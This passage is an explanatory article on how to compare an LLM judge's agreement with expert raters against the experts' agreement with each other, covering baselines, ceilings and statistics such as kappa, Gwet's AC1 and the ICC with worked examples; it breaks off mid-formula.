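# Measuring an AI judge's agreement with experts against the experts' agreement with each other

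## Why a judge's agreement score needs a comparison

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares texts in place of a human rater. Developers use LLM judges because human rating is slow and expensive, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) calls language models the default raters of open-ended text. To show that a judge can be trusted, researchers usually have experts rate some of the same material and report how often the judge agrees with them.

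Suppose a judge gives the same label as an expert on 68% of items. If two experts give the same label on 73% of those items, the judge is only five points below a second expert, and much of its disagreement may be no different from the disagreement among experts. If two experts match on 95%, they evidently share an idea of the right label, and the judge misses it about a third of the time. If they match on only 58%, the judge agrees with a typical expert more often than another expert does, but this may only mean that the task is too loosely defined for anyone to do consistently.

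In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge picked the better of two AI-written research reports, and five human participants gave their own verdicts on each of ten such pairs. The judge matched an individual participant's verdict 68% of the time, while two participants matched each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge ran from 54% to 80%, so its lead over the participants could easily be due to chance. By contrast, the nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave very similar scores, with a correlation of at least 0.939 between any two annotators (1 is perfect). If a judge's scores differ from theirs, disagreement among the annotators is unlikely to be the reason.

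### What judges do, and why experts check them

Judges mostly do one of two tasks, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls pairwise comparison and single answer grading. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score, such as 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added, from 15 pairs for six systems to 1,770 for sixty. Single answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when developers change the judge model.

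Ordinary users are reasonable people to check a judge against for everyday chat, but not for specialised work. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), which compares judges with subject-matter experts, points out that lay users may rank answers by different criteria than experts do. Developers also tune many large models on lay users' preferences, so a judge may assess an answer in clinical dietetics as a lay user would.

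*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares lay and expert ratings of emotional support. Two experts rated 60 items on three qualities. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, respectively. Lay raters were therefore poor substitutes for experts on soothing and reframing. On endorsing, they agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but that agreement was low.

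### Ratings as a table

The table below has a row for each item and a column for each rater. In this invented example, three dietitians and a judge mark six answers about diet as pass or fail. The three columns on the right show the number of matches.

| Item | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Judge | Expert pairs that agree | Experts the judge matches | Most experts any label could match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
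| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | | | | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

*Judge–expert agreement* is how closely the judge's ratings match the experts' ratings on the same items, here 11 matches out of 18, or 61%. The *expert baseline* is the experts' agreement with each other on those items, computed with the same statistic, here 12 out of 18, or 67%. The *theoretical ceiling* is the highest agreement any judge could reach with the given expert labels. Because the three dietitians split on items 4, 5 and 6, a judge can reach at most 15 out of 18, or 83%, by matching the majority on every item.

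All of these figures depend on the reference label, the single label against which researchers score the judge. A study that hired only Expert A would report 83% agreement for this judge, and one that hired only Expert B would report 50%. The judge matches the majority on four of six items (67%) and at least one expert on five of six (83%). The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar spread for a real judge, which reached 0.83 agreement with at least one expert and 0.51 with the majority of experts.

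Researchers often confuse the baseline with the ceiling. *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), for example, describes the near-perfect agreement of its two annotators as "establishing a human ceiling". The confusion matters little there, because the baseline and the ceiling are close when annotators almost never disagree. But in the dietitians' table, a reader who mistook the 67% baseline for the ceiling would think that the judge, at 61%, could gain only 6 points, when it could gain 22.

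The belief that agreement between annotators limits how well a language program can perform is older than LLM judges. Boguslav and Cohen looked for its origin in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017). They found prominent researchers asserting it but nobody citing a source for it. They also found 20 systems that had scored above the annotators' agreement.

### From word senses to GPT-4

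Boguslav and Cohen quote *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, by Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992). Their programs decided which meaning a word had in a text, such as whether "sentence" referred to grammar or to a court. They took human agreement as an upper bound on the programs' measured performance, assuming that unreliable human judgments are the main limit on measurement.

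The bound depended heavily on the task. In an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted cards by the sense of a common noun, and their agreement was 68%. A crude program that ignored context and always chose the most common sense would score about 75% on ambiguous words, so labels with only 68% agreement could not show whether a better program was any good. Gale and his co-authors therefore chose an easier task. They and two colleagues judged whether a word had the same sense in each of two lines, and agreement rose to 96.8%. The measure had also changed, since the 96.8% is each person's agreement with the panel's majority opinion, which is easier to match than another individual's.

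Three decades later, Zheng and colleagues used human agreement to defend the use of an AI judge. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Six chat models answered the questions, and both GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and 58 human raters compared the answers in pairs. The human raters cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues called them experts because most were graduate students and more skilled than typical crowd workers. But the raters judged randomly chosen questions, so they were not domain experts in the way that a lawyer rating legal advice would be.

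| Match rate on MT-Bench | First turn, with ties | First turn, without ties | Second turn, with ties | Second turn, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human rater | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| Two human raters | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| Human majority and a human rater | 81% | 90% | 83% | 91% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

The agreement scores depend heavily on how ties are treated. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed with the order. The "with ties" columns keep all these votes. The "without ties" columns keep only the cases where both judges picked a winner, which discards about a third of the comparisons, presumably including many of the closest ones. The paper's headline claim, that agreement is above 80% and on a par with agreement between humans, comes from the columns without ties.

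Zheng and colleagues distinguish the baseline, which is how often two human raters agree, from the upper bound on a judge's agreement. Their appendix explains that if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three people. They therefore use the agreement between the human majority and an individual rater as the upper bound. On the first turn, with ties included, GPT-4 was three points above the baseline, which is the only comparison most readers remember, and fifteen points below the upper bound.

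A later analysis was less favourable to GPT-4. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that human raters on MT-Bench agreed with each other at a rate of 0.827 and with GPT-4 at 0.671, with chance-corrected values of 0.478 and 0.396. The two raw rates may not come from the same kind of comparison, because the human figure is close to what Zheng and colleagues found without ties, while the GPT-4 figure is close to what they found with ties.

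### Conditions for a fair comparison

A judge's agreement with experts can be compared with the experts' agreement with each other only if the judge and the experts rate the same items under the same instructions and researchers compute both figures with the same statistic. The experts must also come from the field in question and rate independently. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) trace similar conditions to Klaus Krippendorff, whose alpha coefficient is a common measure of agreement. Krippendorff also required that raters be interchangeable. Elangovan and colleagues argue that a person and a model are not, because chance-corrected measures allow for random human slips, while a model's errors tend to be systematic. Even a fair comparison therefore doesn't show whether the judge errs in the way an expert would.

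The simplest condition to check is that the judge and the experts graded the same items. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several judges graded the same responses to the same 101 tasks. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures, calculated its judge's agreement and its human baseline on different sets of pairs. The judge matched 72.4% of 2,990 decisive human preferences, while the human baseline of 59.1% came from only the 154 pairs that more than one person had annotated. With so few pairs, the baseline has a sampling error of about eight points either way. The mix of items also matters, because the judge's own rate was 65.1% on one kind of pair and 75.3% on another in the same dataset.

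The choice between two reasonable statistics can change whether the judge or the experts score higher. In *PRBench*, the best judge's agreement with the experts was slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other on Cohen's kappa (0.605 against 0.589), but slightly lower on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights each label equally (0.802 against 0.813). A subtler mismatch arises when researchers compare the judge with an average of several experts, but compare experts only with each other. Averaging cancels individual quirks, so the average is easier to match. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this effect on answers in eight Indian languages. For one rubric, the correlation between a judge and a single rater was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two raters. When the same judges were scored against the mean of three raters, their correlation rose to 0.519, which made them seem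 to agree with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other. Researchers can avoid this by holding one rater out, then scoring that rater and the judge against the mean of the others.

The same problem affects *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where the judge's scores correlated better with the mean of 16 experts than the experts did with one another. The experts' average pairwise correlation was only 0.158. On a rough calculation that treats all experts as alike, a seventeenth expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 16. The judge would need to beat that figure to count as closer to the consensus than an individual expert.

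*Tiny Moves* (2026) gave its human raters the exact prompt that the judge received, and the raters labeled independently, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. MT-Bench's raters were less independent of the judge. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website displayed GPT-4's reasoning and offered a chance to change the vote, which raters were willing to do in 34% of cases. Any vote changed at that stage partly reflects GPT-4's judgment.

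The experts must come from the same field, which rules out the common shortcut of borrowing a baseline from an earlier study. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support for people posting on Reddit, judges reached 0.49 to 0.69 agreement with five psychology experts, ties included. The paper compares these figures with the MT-Bench baseline of 0.63, which measures agreement among graduate students comparing general chatbot answers. There is no reason to expect psychologists to agree at the same rate about emotional support. Agreement can vary even within a single panel. In *What Users Cannot See*, agreement between the two experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 depending on the quality they were rating. A baseline from general raters is also flawed because they may agree with each other on criteria an expert would reject.

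The experts and judges in *MindTailor* also did different tasks. The experts scored and ranked four responses at a time, while the judges chose between two. Converting the experts' scores into wins, losses and ties gave agreement 6 to 11 points higher than converting their rankings, enough to put a judge on either side of the borrowed 0.63. The experts' ratings, converted the same way, could have supplied a proper baseline. It would not have been fully independent, because after a first round with low agreement, the researchers refined the scoring guide and asked the experts furthest from the median on disputed items to rate those items again.

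## How match rates, chance-corrected coefficients and correlations differ

Researchers report agreement as match rates, kappas, correlations and several other statistics, and the same ratings can show excellent agreement on one statistic and poor agreement on another. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, that scores from different statistics are not always comparable. Which statistic to use depends on the type of rating, the number of raters, whether some ratings are missing and whether chance agreement matters.

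An invented example shows how far the statistics can diverge. An expert and a judge read the same 100 answers and each call 90 acceptable, but their two sets of 90 differ slightly.

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: acceptable | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Expert: unacceptable | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The *match rate* is the share of items that both raters label the same way, here (84 + 4) / 100 = 0.88. It is easy to understand and assumes nothing about the raters. But two raters who labelled at random, each calling 90% of answers acceptable, would match on 82% of them on average, only six points below the judge's rate. They would both say "acceptable" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and "unacceptable" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

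### Correcting for chance

Most chance-corrected coefficients for labels share one form. If M is the match rate and E is the match rate expected by chance, then

coefficient = (M − E) / (1 − E)

Chance-corrected coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for anything worse. They differ in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance.

*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement between two raters. Its chance term is E = Σ aₖbₖ, where aₖ and bₖ are the shares of items to which each rater gives label k. This is the agreement expected if the raters labelled independently of each other but kept their own proportions of each label. In the example, E is 0.82, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33.

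*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to any number of raters, provided every item has the same number of ratings. For an item with m raters, of whom nₖ choose label k, the share of matching pairs is Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (m(m − 1)), and M is the average of this share over all items. The chance term is E = Σ pₖ², where pₖ is label k's share of all the ratings. The chance term ignores who gave which label, so it treats raters as interchangeable. For the three dietitians in the earlier table, 12 of 18 pairs match and 10 of the 18 labels are "pass", so M = 0.667, E = 0.506 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.325.

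*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement as 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ. For plain labels, Dₒ is the share of pairs that differ within items, and Dₑ is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the whole table differ. Alpha treats raters as interchangeable, allows missing ratings and corrects for small samples. The correction makes it 0.34 in the example. The two-rater version is closer to Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools both raters' labels, than to Cohen's kappa, although James describes it as equivalent to kappa. Alpha and kappa diverge when the two raters use the labels in different proportions.

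*Bennett's S* assumes that raters choosing by chance would pick all labels equally often, so with q labels E = 1/q. With two labels, S = 2M − 1, which medical researchers call PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. In the example, S is 0.76.

*Gwet's AC1* assumes that raters guess only on items they find hard, and that they then guess evenly among the labels. Its estimate of the amount of guessing falls as the labels become more lopsided. Its chance term is E = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (q − 1), which for two labels is 2p(1 − p). In the example, E is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.70 / 0.82 = 0.85.

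When there are two labels and the two raters give each label equally often, the terms for chance agreement in kappa and AC1 add up to 1. As one label becomes more common, kappa's chance term rises and AC1's falls.

The table below adds two comparisons. In the balanced set, the expert and the judge each call 50 answers acceptable, and the four cells are 44, 6, 6 and 44. In the last column, the expert's labels are the same as in the original example, but the judge calls every answer acceptable regardless of content.

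| Statistic | Chance term E | Original set (90% acceptable) | Balanced set | Judge that always says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | None | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | Σ aₖbₖ | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Σ pₖ² | 0.33 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As Fleiss' kappa, corrected for sample size | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Bennett's S (PABAK) | 1/q | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
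| Gwet's AC1 | Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (q − 1) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

### What prevalence does to kappa

Prevalence is how common each label is in the set. The match rate is 0.88 on both the balanced set and the original one, but kappa falls from 0.76 on the balanced set to 0.33 on the original. It is only about half true that the judge is equally good on both sets and kappa is lower because of the mix of answers.

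In the balanced set, the judge matches the expert on 88% of both the acceptable and the unacceptable answers. In the original set, it matches the expert on 93% of the acceptable answers but only 40% of the unacceptable ones. If the judge had kept its 88% on both kinds of answer while the share of acceptable answers rose to 90%, the match rate would still be 0.88, but kappa would be 0.53. Prevalence alone therefore lowers kappa from 0.76 to 0.53. The further fall to 0.33 reflects a real weakness, since the judge accepts six of the ten answers that the expert rejects.

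Kappa also becomes less precise when one label is rare, because its formula divides the sampling error in the match rate by a smaller number (0.18 in the original set, compared with 0.50 in the balanced one). With 100 answers, and treating the chance term as fixed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.69 in the original set and from about 0.63 to 0.89 in the balanced one.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines whether translated tests of language models can stand in for tests written in the local language. Three professional annotators per language marked 100 test questions as culturally sensitive or not. The Danish questions came from citizenship and residence exams, and 277 of the 300 Danish labels were "sensitive". All three annotators agreed on 84 questions, and the mean match rate between pairs of annotators was 0.89. Fleiss' kappa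 was only 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.51, while AC1 was 0.88. The two coefficients differ only in their estimate of chance agreement, which is about 0.86 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.14 for AC1.

The choice of statistic even changes which annotators appear more reliable. The Norwegian annotators had a lower match rate (0.77) and a lower AC1 (0.60) than the Danish ones, but their labels were less lopsided and their kappa was higher (0.44).

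### Ratings on a scale

The statistics above, when applied to plain labels, treat a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* corrects this by making larger gaps cost more:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of items that one rater scores i and the other scores j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance under Cohen's assumption. The weight wᵢⱼ is |i − j| for linear weights and (i − j)² for quadratic weights. Alpha can use similar distances instead of its all-or-nothing rule, and AC2 extends AC1 by giving partial credit for near misses.

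*Pearson's correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

*Spearman's correlation* is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks, so it measures only whether two raters put the items in the same order. Neither correlation has a chance term, although both are close to 0 for unrelated scores. They also don't require raters to use the scale in the same way, so a judge can be harsher than the expert, or spread its scores more widely, and still have a perfect correlation.

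The *intraclass correlation (ICC)* can take harshness into account. It treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and an error. If V stands for the variance of each part, then

ICC(2,1) = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error))

This version, which some researchers write as ICC(A,1), treats the raters as a random sample from a larger population and describes a single rater. ICC(3,1) treats these particular raters as the only ones of interest and measures consistency, so it leaves out V(raters) and ignores differences in harshness. ICC(1,1) is for studies in which different raters score each item. If k replaces the second number in the brackets, the ICC describes the average of k raters. ICC(2,k) divides V(raters) and V(error) by k, so it is never lower than a positive ICC(2,1). A single-rater ICC of 0.50 becomes 0.83 for the average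 of five raters, even though any two of them agree no better than before.

Suppose an expert scores 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and gives scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 25 answers each. An AI judge scores every answer one point lower.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact match rate | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
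| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | 1 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1 |

All of these values are correct. A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots gives better answers can use this judge as it is, because it puts the answers in the expert's order. But if an answer needs a 3 to pass, the judge fails 25 answers that the expert would pass. The exact match rate of 0 makes the judge look worse than it is, since adding one point to each of its scores would make them all match the expert's.

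Real judges show the same pattern in milder form. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with human raters on how relevant legal passages were to a query, on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-4o, the best of them, matched the human score on 56% of items. Its kappa was 0.35, its Spearman correlation 0.73, its alpha 0.70 and its AC2 with quadratic weights 0.78. Much of the gap between kappa and alpha probably comes from near misses, which unweighted kappa counts as complete disagreements. The order of two weaker judges depended on the statistic. Llama 2 70B ranked the passages more like the human raters did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68 against 0.53 for Prometheus 2 8x7B, but it matched the human score on only 26% of items, against 40% for Prometheus.

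Since no single statistic covers all these uses, some studies report several and explain why. In *BenGER* (2026), Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues test language models on German legal exam cases, which law graders mark from 0 to 18 points. They compare the judge with human reviewers and give a reason for each statistic:

- Pearson and Spearman correlations show whether the judge's grades rise and fall with the reviewers' average, and the order matters because the benchmark exists to rank systems.
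- The mean absolute error gives the size of the judge's deviations in grade points, which would reveal a judge that is consistently too strict.
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement on whether a solution passes, the one yes-or-no decision on which German grading turns. A judge can correlate well with reviewers and still differ from them around the pass mark.
- ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) describe the human reviewers alone, singly and as an average, and show how reliable the reference grades are.

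The judge's correlation of 0.76 and its kappa of 0.60 therefore measure different things, and neither is an upper or lower estimate of the other. A reader also can't simply subtract the judge's correlation from the reviewers' ICC, because differences in strictness lower the ICC but don't affect the correlation.

### Which correction suits skewed labels

Skewed ratings are common in tests of language models because good models produce mostly good answers. Researchers disagree about which coefficient to use for skewed ratings.

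Critics of kappa argue that it can be close to zero even when raters nearly always agree. Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 for this reason, and warn that alpha has the same weakness. In their appendix, however, they define AC2 with a denominator based on 1 − Σ pₖ². This is also the denominator of Fleiss' kappa, and it shrinks as one label becomes more dominant. In the 100-answer example it is 0.18, whereas the denominator of AC1 is 0.82.

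Apart from the effect of one label being common, kappa can rise when raters differ more in how often they use each label. Suppose two raters match on 60 of 100 items. If one calls 60 items acceptable and the other calls 70 acceptable, kappa is 0.13. If the second rater calls only 30 acceptable and they still match on 60 items, kappa rises to 0.26. This happens because Cohen's formula calculates expected chance agreement from each rater's own proportions, and that expected agreement is lower in the second case.

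*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) illustrates the critics' case. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues used a language model to extract legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments. Two experts in tax law scored the extracted text from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and on most of these almost every score was a 4 or a 5. The experts gave the same score for form to 22 of 28 summaries and were never more than a point apart. AC2 with quadratic weights was 0.98, but weighted kappa was −0.11. Their scores for how general each legal issue should be varied more and matched less often (64% against 79%), yet the quadratic kappa was 0.48. Both experts gave the outcome field a 5 every time, which left kappa undefined. Piccioli and colleagues conclude that kappa is unstable and uninformative on its own when ratings bunch at the top, and they use AC2 as their main coefficient.

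The reported average scores for the form of the summaries explain the kappa of −0.11. One expert gave four 4s and the other gave two, all the other scores were 5s, and the two experts never gave a 4 to the same summary. The data therefore contain no sign that the experts recognised the same summaries as weaker, but with only six 4s, there is also almost no evidence that they could not. A kappa near zero describes this fairly, but it does not prove that the experts disagreed about the general standard of the summaries.

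The high AC2 is also less impressive than it looks. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, scores one point apart earn 15/16 of the credit for an exact match. If two experts each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every summary, their expected AC2 would be about 0.94. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would score 0.99 against the expert who gave four 4s, slightly above the 0.98 between the two experts. Anyone who compared the judge with the expert baseline using AC2 would conclude that it was as good as a tax lawyer.

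The same thing happens in the 100-answer example, and this is the main argument for kappa. The judge that always says "acceptable" has a kappa of 0, which is appropriate because it cannot tell good answers from bad ones. But its AC1 is 0.89 and its PABAK is 0.80, both higher than the scores of the judge that catches four of the ten bad answers. A judge that labelled 90% of answers acceptable at random would have an expected AC1 of 0.78. AC1 and PABAK are reasonable measures of how often two raters will give the same label on similar material, but poor measures of whether a judge can find the rare bad answer, which is often the reason for using a judge.

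Kappa or alpha is therefore the safer main coefficient for testing a judge, as long as the study has enough examples of the rare label. If it has only ten, no coefficient can make up for the lack of data. Publishing the full table of counts is more useful, or at least reporting that the judge caught four of the ten answers the expert rejected and wrongly rejected six others. Reporting AC1 beside kappa does no harm, and James notes that some recent studies with very uneven labels do this. A large gap between the two means that most of the agreement is on the common label.

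An expert baseline also partly addresses the problem of skewed prevalence, because the experts rate the same answers as the judge. If two experts reach a kappa of 0.80 on a set of 100 answers, prevalence alone cannot explain why the judge reaches only 0.33 on that set.

### How the grading scale shifts the ICC

The range of a rating scale can change the measured agreement even when the statistic stays the same. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six existing benchmarks. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the wider scales had larger numbers but didn't allow finer distinctions.

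| Scale | ICC between average human and average model score | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Moving from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the ICC by about 0.05, with the same items, people and models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the drop was much larger, from 0.565 to 0.404. But on MT-Bench the ICC was highest on the 0–10 scale, and on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, it was highest on the 0–100 scale. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so these rankings are tentative. Because the scale can change the ICC, a judge's ICC on one scale can't be fairly compared with an expert baseline ICC on another, even for the same answers.

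The ICC also depends on how much the items differ, much as kappa depends on prevalence. On the 0–5 scale, the average human and model scores were closer together on MT-Bench (a gap of 8.5% of the scale) than on STS-B (10.2%), but the ICC was only 0.517 on MT-Bench, against 0.905 on STS-B. This is most likely because the MT-Bench answers were more alike in quality, which left little variance between items. Mixing very different items raises the ICC. Three of the six benchmarks had an ICC below 0.6 on the 0–5 scale, but the ICC for all 150 items together was 0.853, because differences between the benchmarks added to the variance between items.

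The study's human reliability figure of 0.957 on the 0–5 scale is not a suitable baseline for the 0.853. It appears to be the reliability of the average of all 12 students, in which case the ICC for a single student would be about 0.65. The 0.853 measures agreement between the average of 12 people and the average of six models. Li and colleagues also scored each model separately against the human average, and on the 0–5 scale these ICCs ranged from 0.596 for Mistral to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Holding out one student at a time, as described earlier, would give a proper baseline for these ICCs.

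### Why "substantial" agreement is not a baseline

Many studies avoid the need for an expert baseline by translating the coefficient into a word. The usual source is a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | No agreement |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
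| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these cut-offs, and other authorities use different ones. A coefficient of 0.70 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "fair to good" on Joseph Fleiss's, while social scientists who follow Krippendorff's convention for alpha would draw only tentative conclusions from it. James points out that no set of thresholds is universally accepted, and cites a proposal to replace fixed cut-offs with benchmarks obtained by repeating the annotation.

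Words such as "fair" and "substantial" also have every problem of the coefficients they describe. In the 100-answer example, the judge's agreement with the expert is "fair" by kappa, "substantial" by PABAK and "almost perfect" by AC1, all from the same four counts. The word can also change with the number of labels. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time, their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, and all labels are equally common. Their kappa is then 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten. The description of their agreement changes from "moderate" to "substantial" although their accuracy stays the same.

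Even a perfectly calibrated label such as "moderate" would not show how closely experts agree with each other on the same task. In the emotional support study described earlier, lay raters' agreement with experts would count as "moderate" on both soothing and endorsing, yet it was far below the experts' agreement with each other on soothing and equal to it on endorsing.

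## What expert disagreement implies about the best possible judge

Even when two experts match on only 68% of items, a judge could match an expert more often than that. Two experts can disagree because of individual variation in either one's labels. A judge that always gives the label most experts would choose adds no variation of its own, so its disagreements with an expert come only from the variation in that expert's labels.

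### Yes-or-no labels

Suppose that 80% of all dietitians would pass a particular answer, and that each dietitian decides independently. Call this share p. Two dietitians agree if both pass the answer or both fail it, so

agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A judge cannot know which dietitian will turn up for the comparison, so its best policy is to give the more common label every time. Then

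best judge's agreement with one expert = max(p, 1 − p)

which is 0.80. When p is at least one half, the best judge's lead over a second expert is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never negative. The lead is zero when experts are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 points when p is 0.75.

In practice p varies from item to item, and researchers can't tell how from the average agreement alone. Suppose experts are unanimous on 36% of items and evenly split on the other 64%. Two experts still agree on 68% of items, but the best possible judge also matches an expert on only 68%, because any answer to an evenly split item has a 50% chance of matching. A baseline of 68% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 68% to 80%. When there are two possible labels and the baseline is A, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. Estimating it more precisely requires labels from several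 experts on each item, which also allow researchers to separate clear items from contested ones.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the lowest possible error rate on a two-label task from the share of labellers who choose each label. Simply averaging the minority's share over all items gives too low an estimate when panels are small. If each expert has an 80% chance of choosing the more likely label, the best judge would disagree with a new expert 20% of the time, but the average minority share is 16% with three experts and 18.6% with five. The paper's unbiased method also requires knowing which label is really more likely for each item.

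The choice of reference label changes all of these figures. With p = 0.8 for every item, they are:

| Comparison | Formula | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.68 |
| Best judge and one expert | max(p, 1 − p) | 0.80 |
| Best judge and the majority of three experts | p³ + 3p²(1 − p) | 0.896 |
| Expert and the majority of three that includes them | 1 − p(1 − p) | 0.84 |
| Expert and the majority of three others | 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 | 0.738 |

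A judge that is worse than an expert can look better if its agreement with a majority of experts is compared with the agreement between two individual experts. Suppose the judge gives the more common label on 75% of items, and a typical expert gives it on 80%. The judge then matches the majority of three experts on 70% of items, while two experts match each other on 68%. Comparing those two figures would make the judge look better than an expert, but it is worse on both fair comparisons. It matches a single expert less often than another expert does (65% against 68%), and it matches the majority of three experts less often than a fourth expert does (70% against 74%).

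Using the 0.84 leads to the reverse mistake. Experts in the majority helped choose the reference label, which raises their agreement with it, so a researcher who compared the best possible judge's 0.80 with this 0.84 would think that even a perfect judge was worse than an expert. The 83% ceiling in the dietitians' table is also inflated, because it assumes the judge matches the majority even when chance put two unusual experts on the panel. It is a true maximum for those labels, but a judge that cannot see the votes is unlikely to reach it. Zheng and colleagues' upper bound for MT-Bench seems to be inflated in the same way, since their example counts each person as part of the majority.

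*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) mixes two of these comparisons. Its judges scored AI submissions on three qualities. The study compared each judge with the combined label of five experts, but compared the experts only with one another. On validity, the judge's kappa was 0.82, while pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. A combined label is easier to match than an individual's, so a judge that only reaches the bottom of the experts' range is probably somewhat worse than a typical expert, although the paper calls the two levels of agreement comparable. The study also reports kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 between the judge and individual experts, which are the right figures to compare with the kappas between experts.

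### Scores on a scale

For scores, the corresponding result comes from a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, the *correction for attenuation*. Random error in two sets of scores weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets, meaning the share of the variance in each that is not random error.

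To apply the formula to experts, treat each score as the item's true value plus an error. The true value here is the average that a very large number of experts would give, and the errors are unrelated to it and to each other. If the experts are equally reliable, the correlation between two of them is

R = V(items) / (V(items) + V(error))

A perfect judge gives the true value every time. Its covariance with an expert is V(items), because the expert's errors are unrelated to the true values. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

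V(items) / √(V(items) × (V(items) + V(error))) = √R

If two experts correlate at 0.49, a perfect judge therefore correlates at 0.70 with either of them.

Averaging several experts cancels some of the error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k experts as

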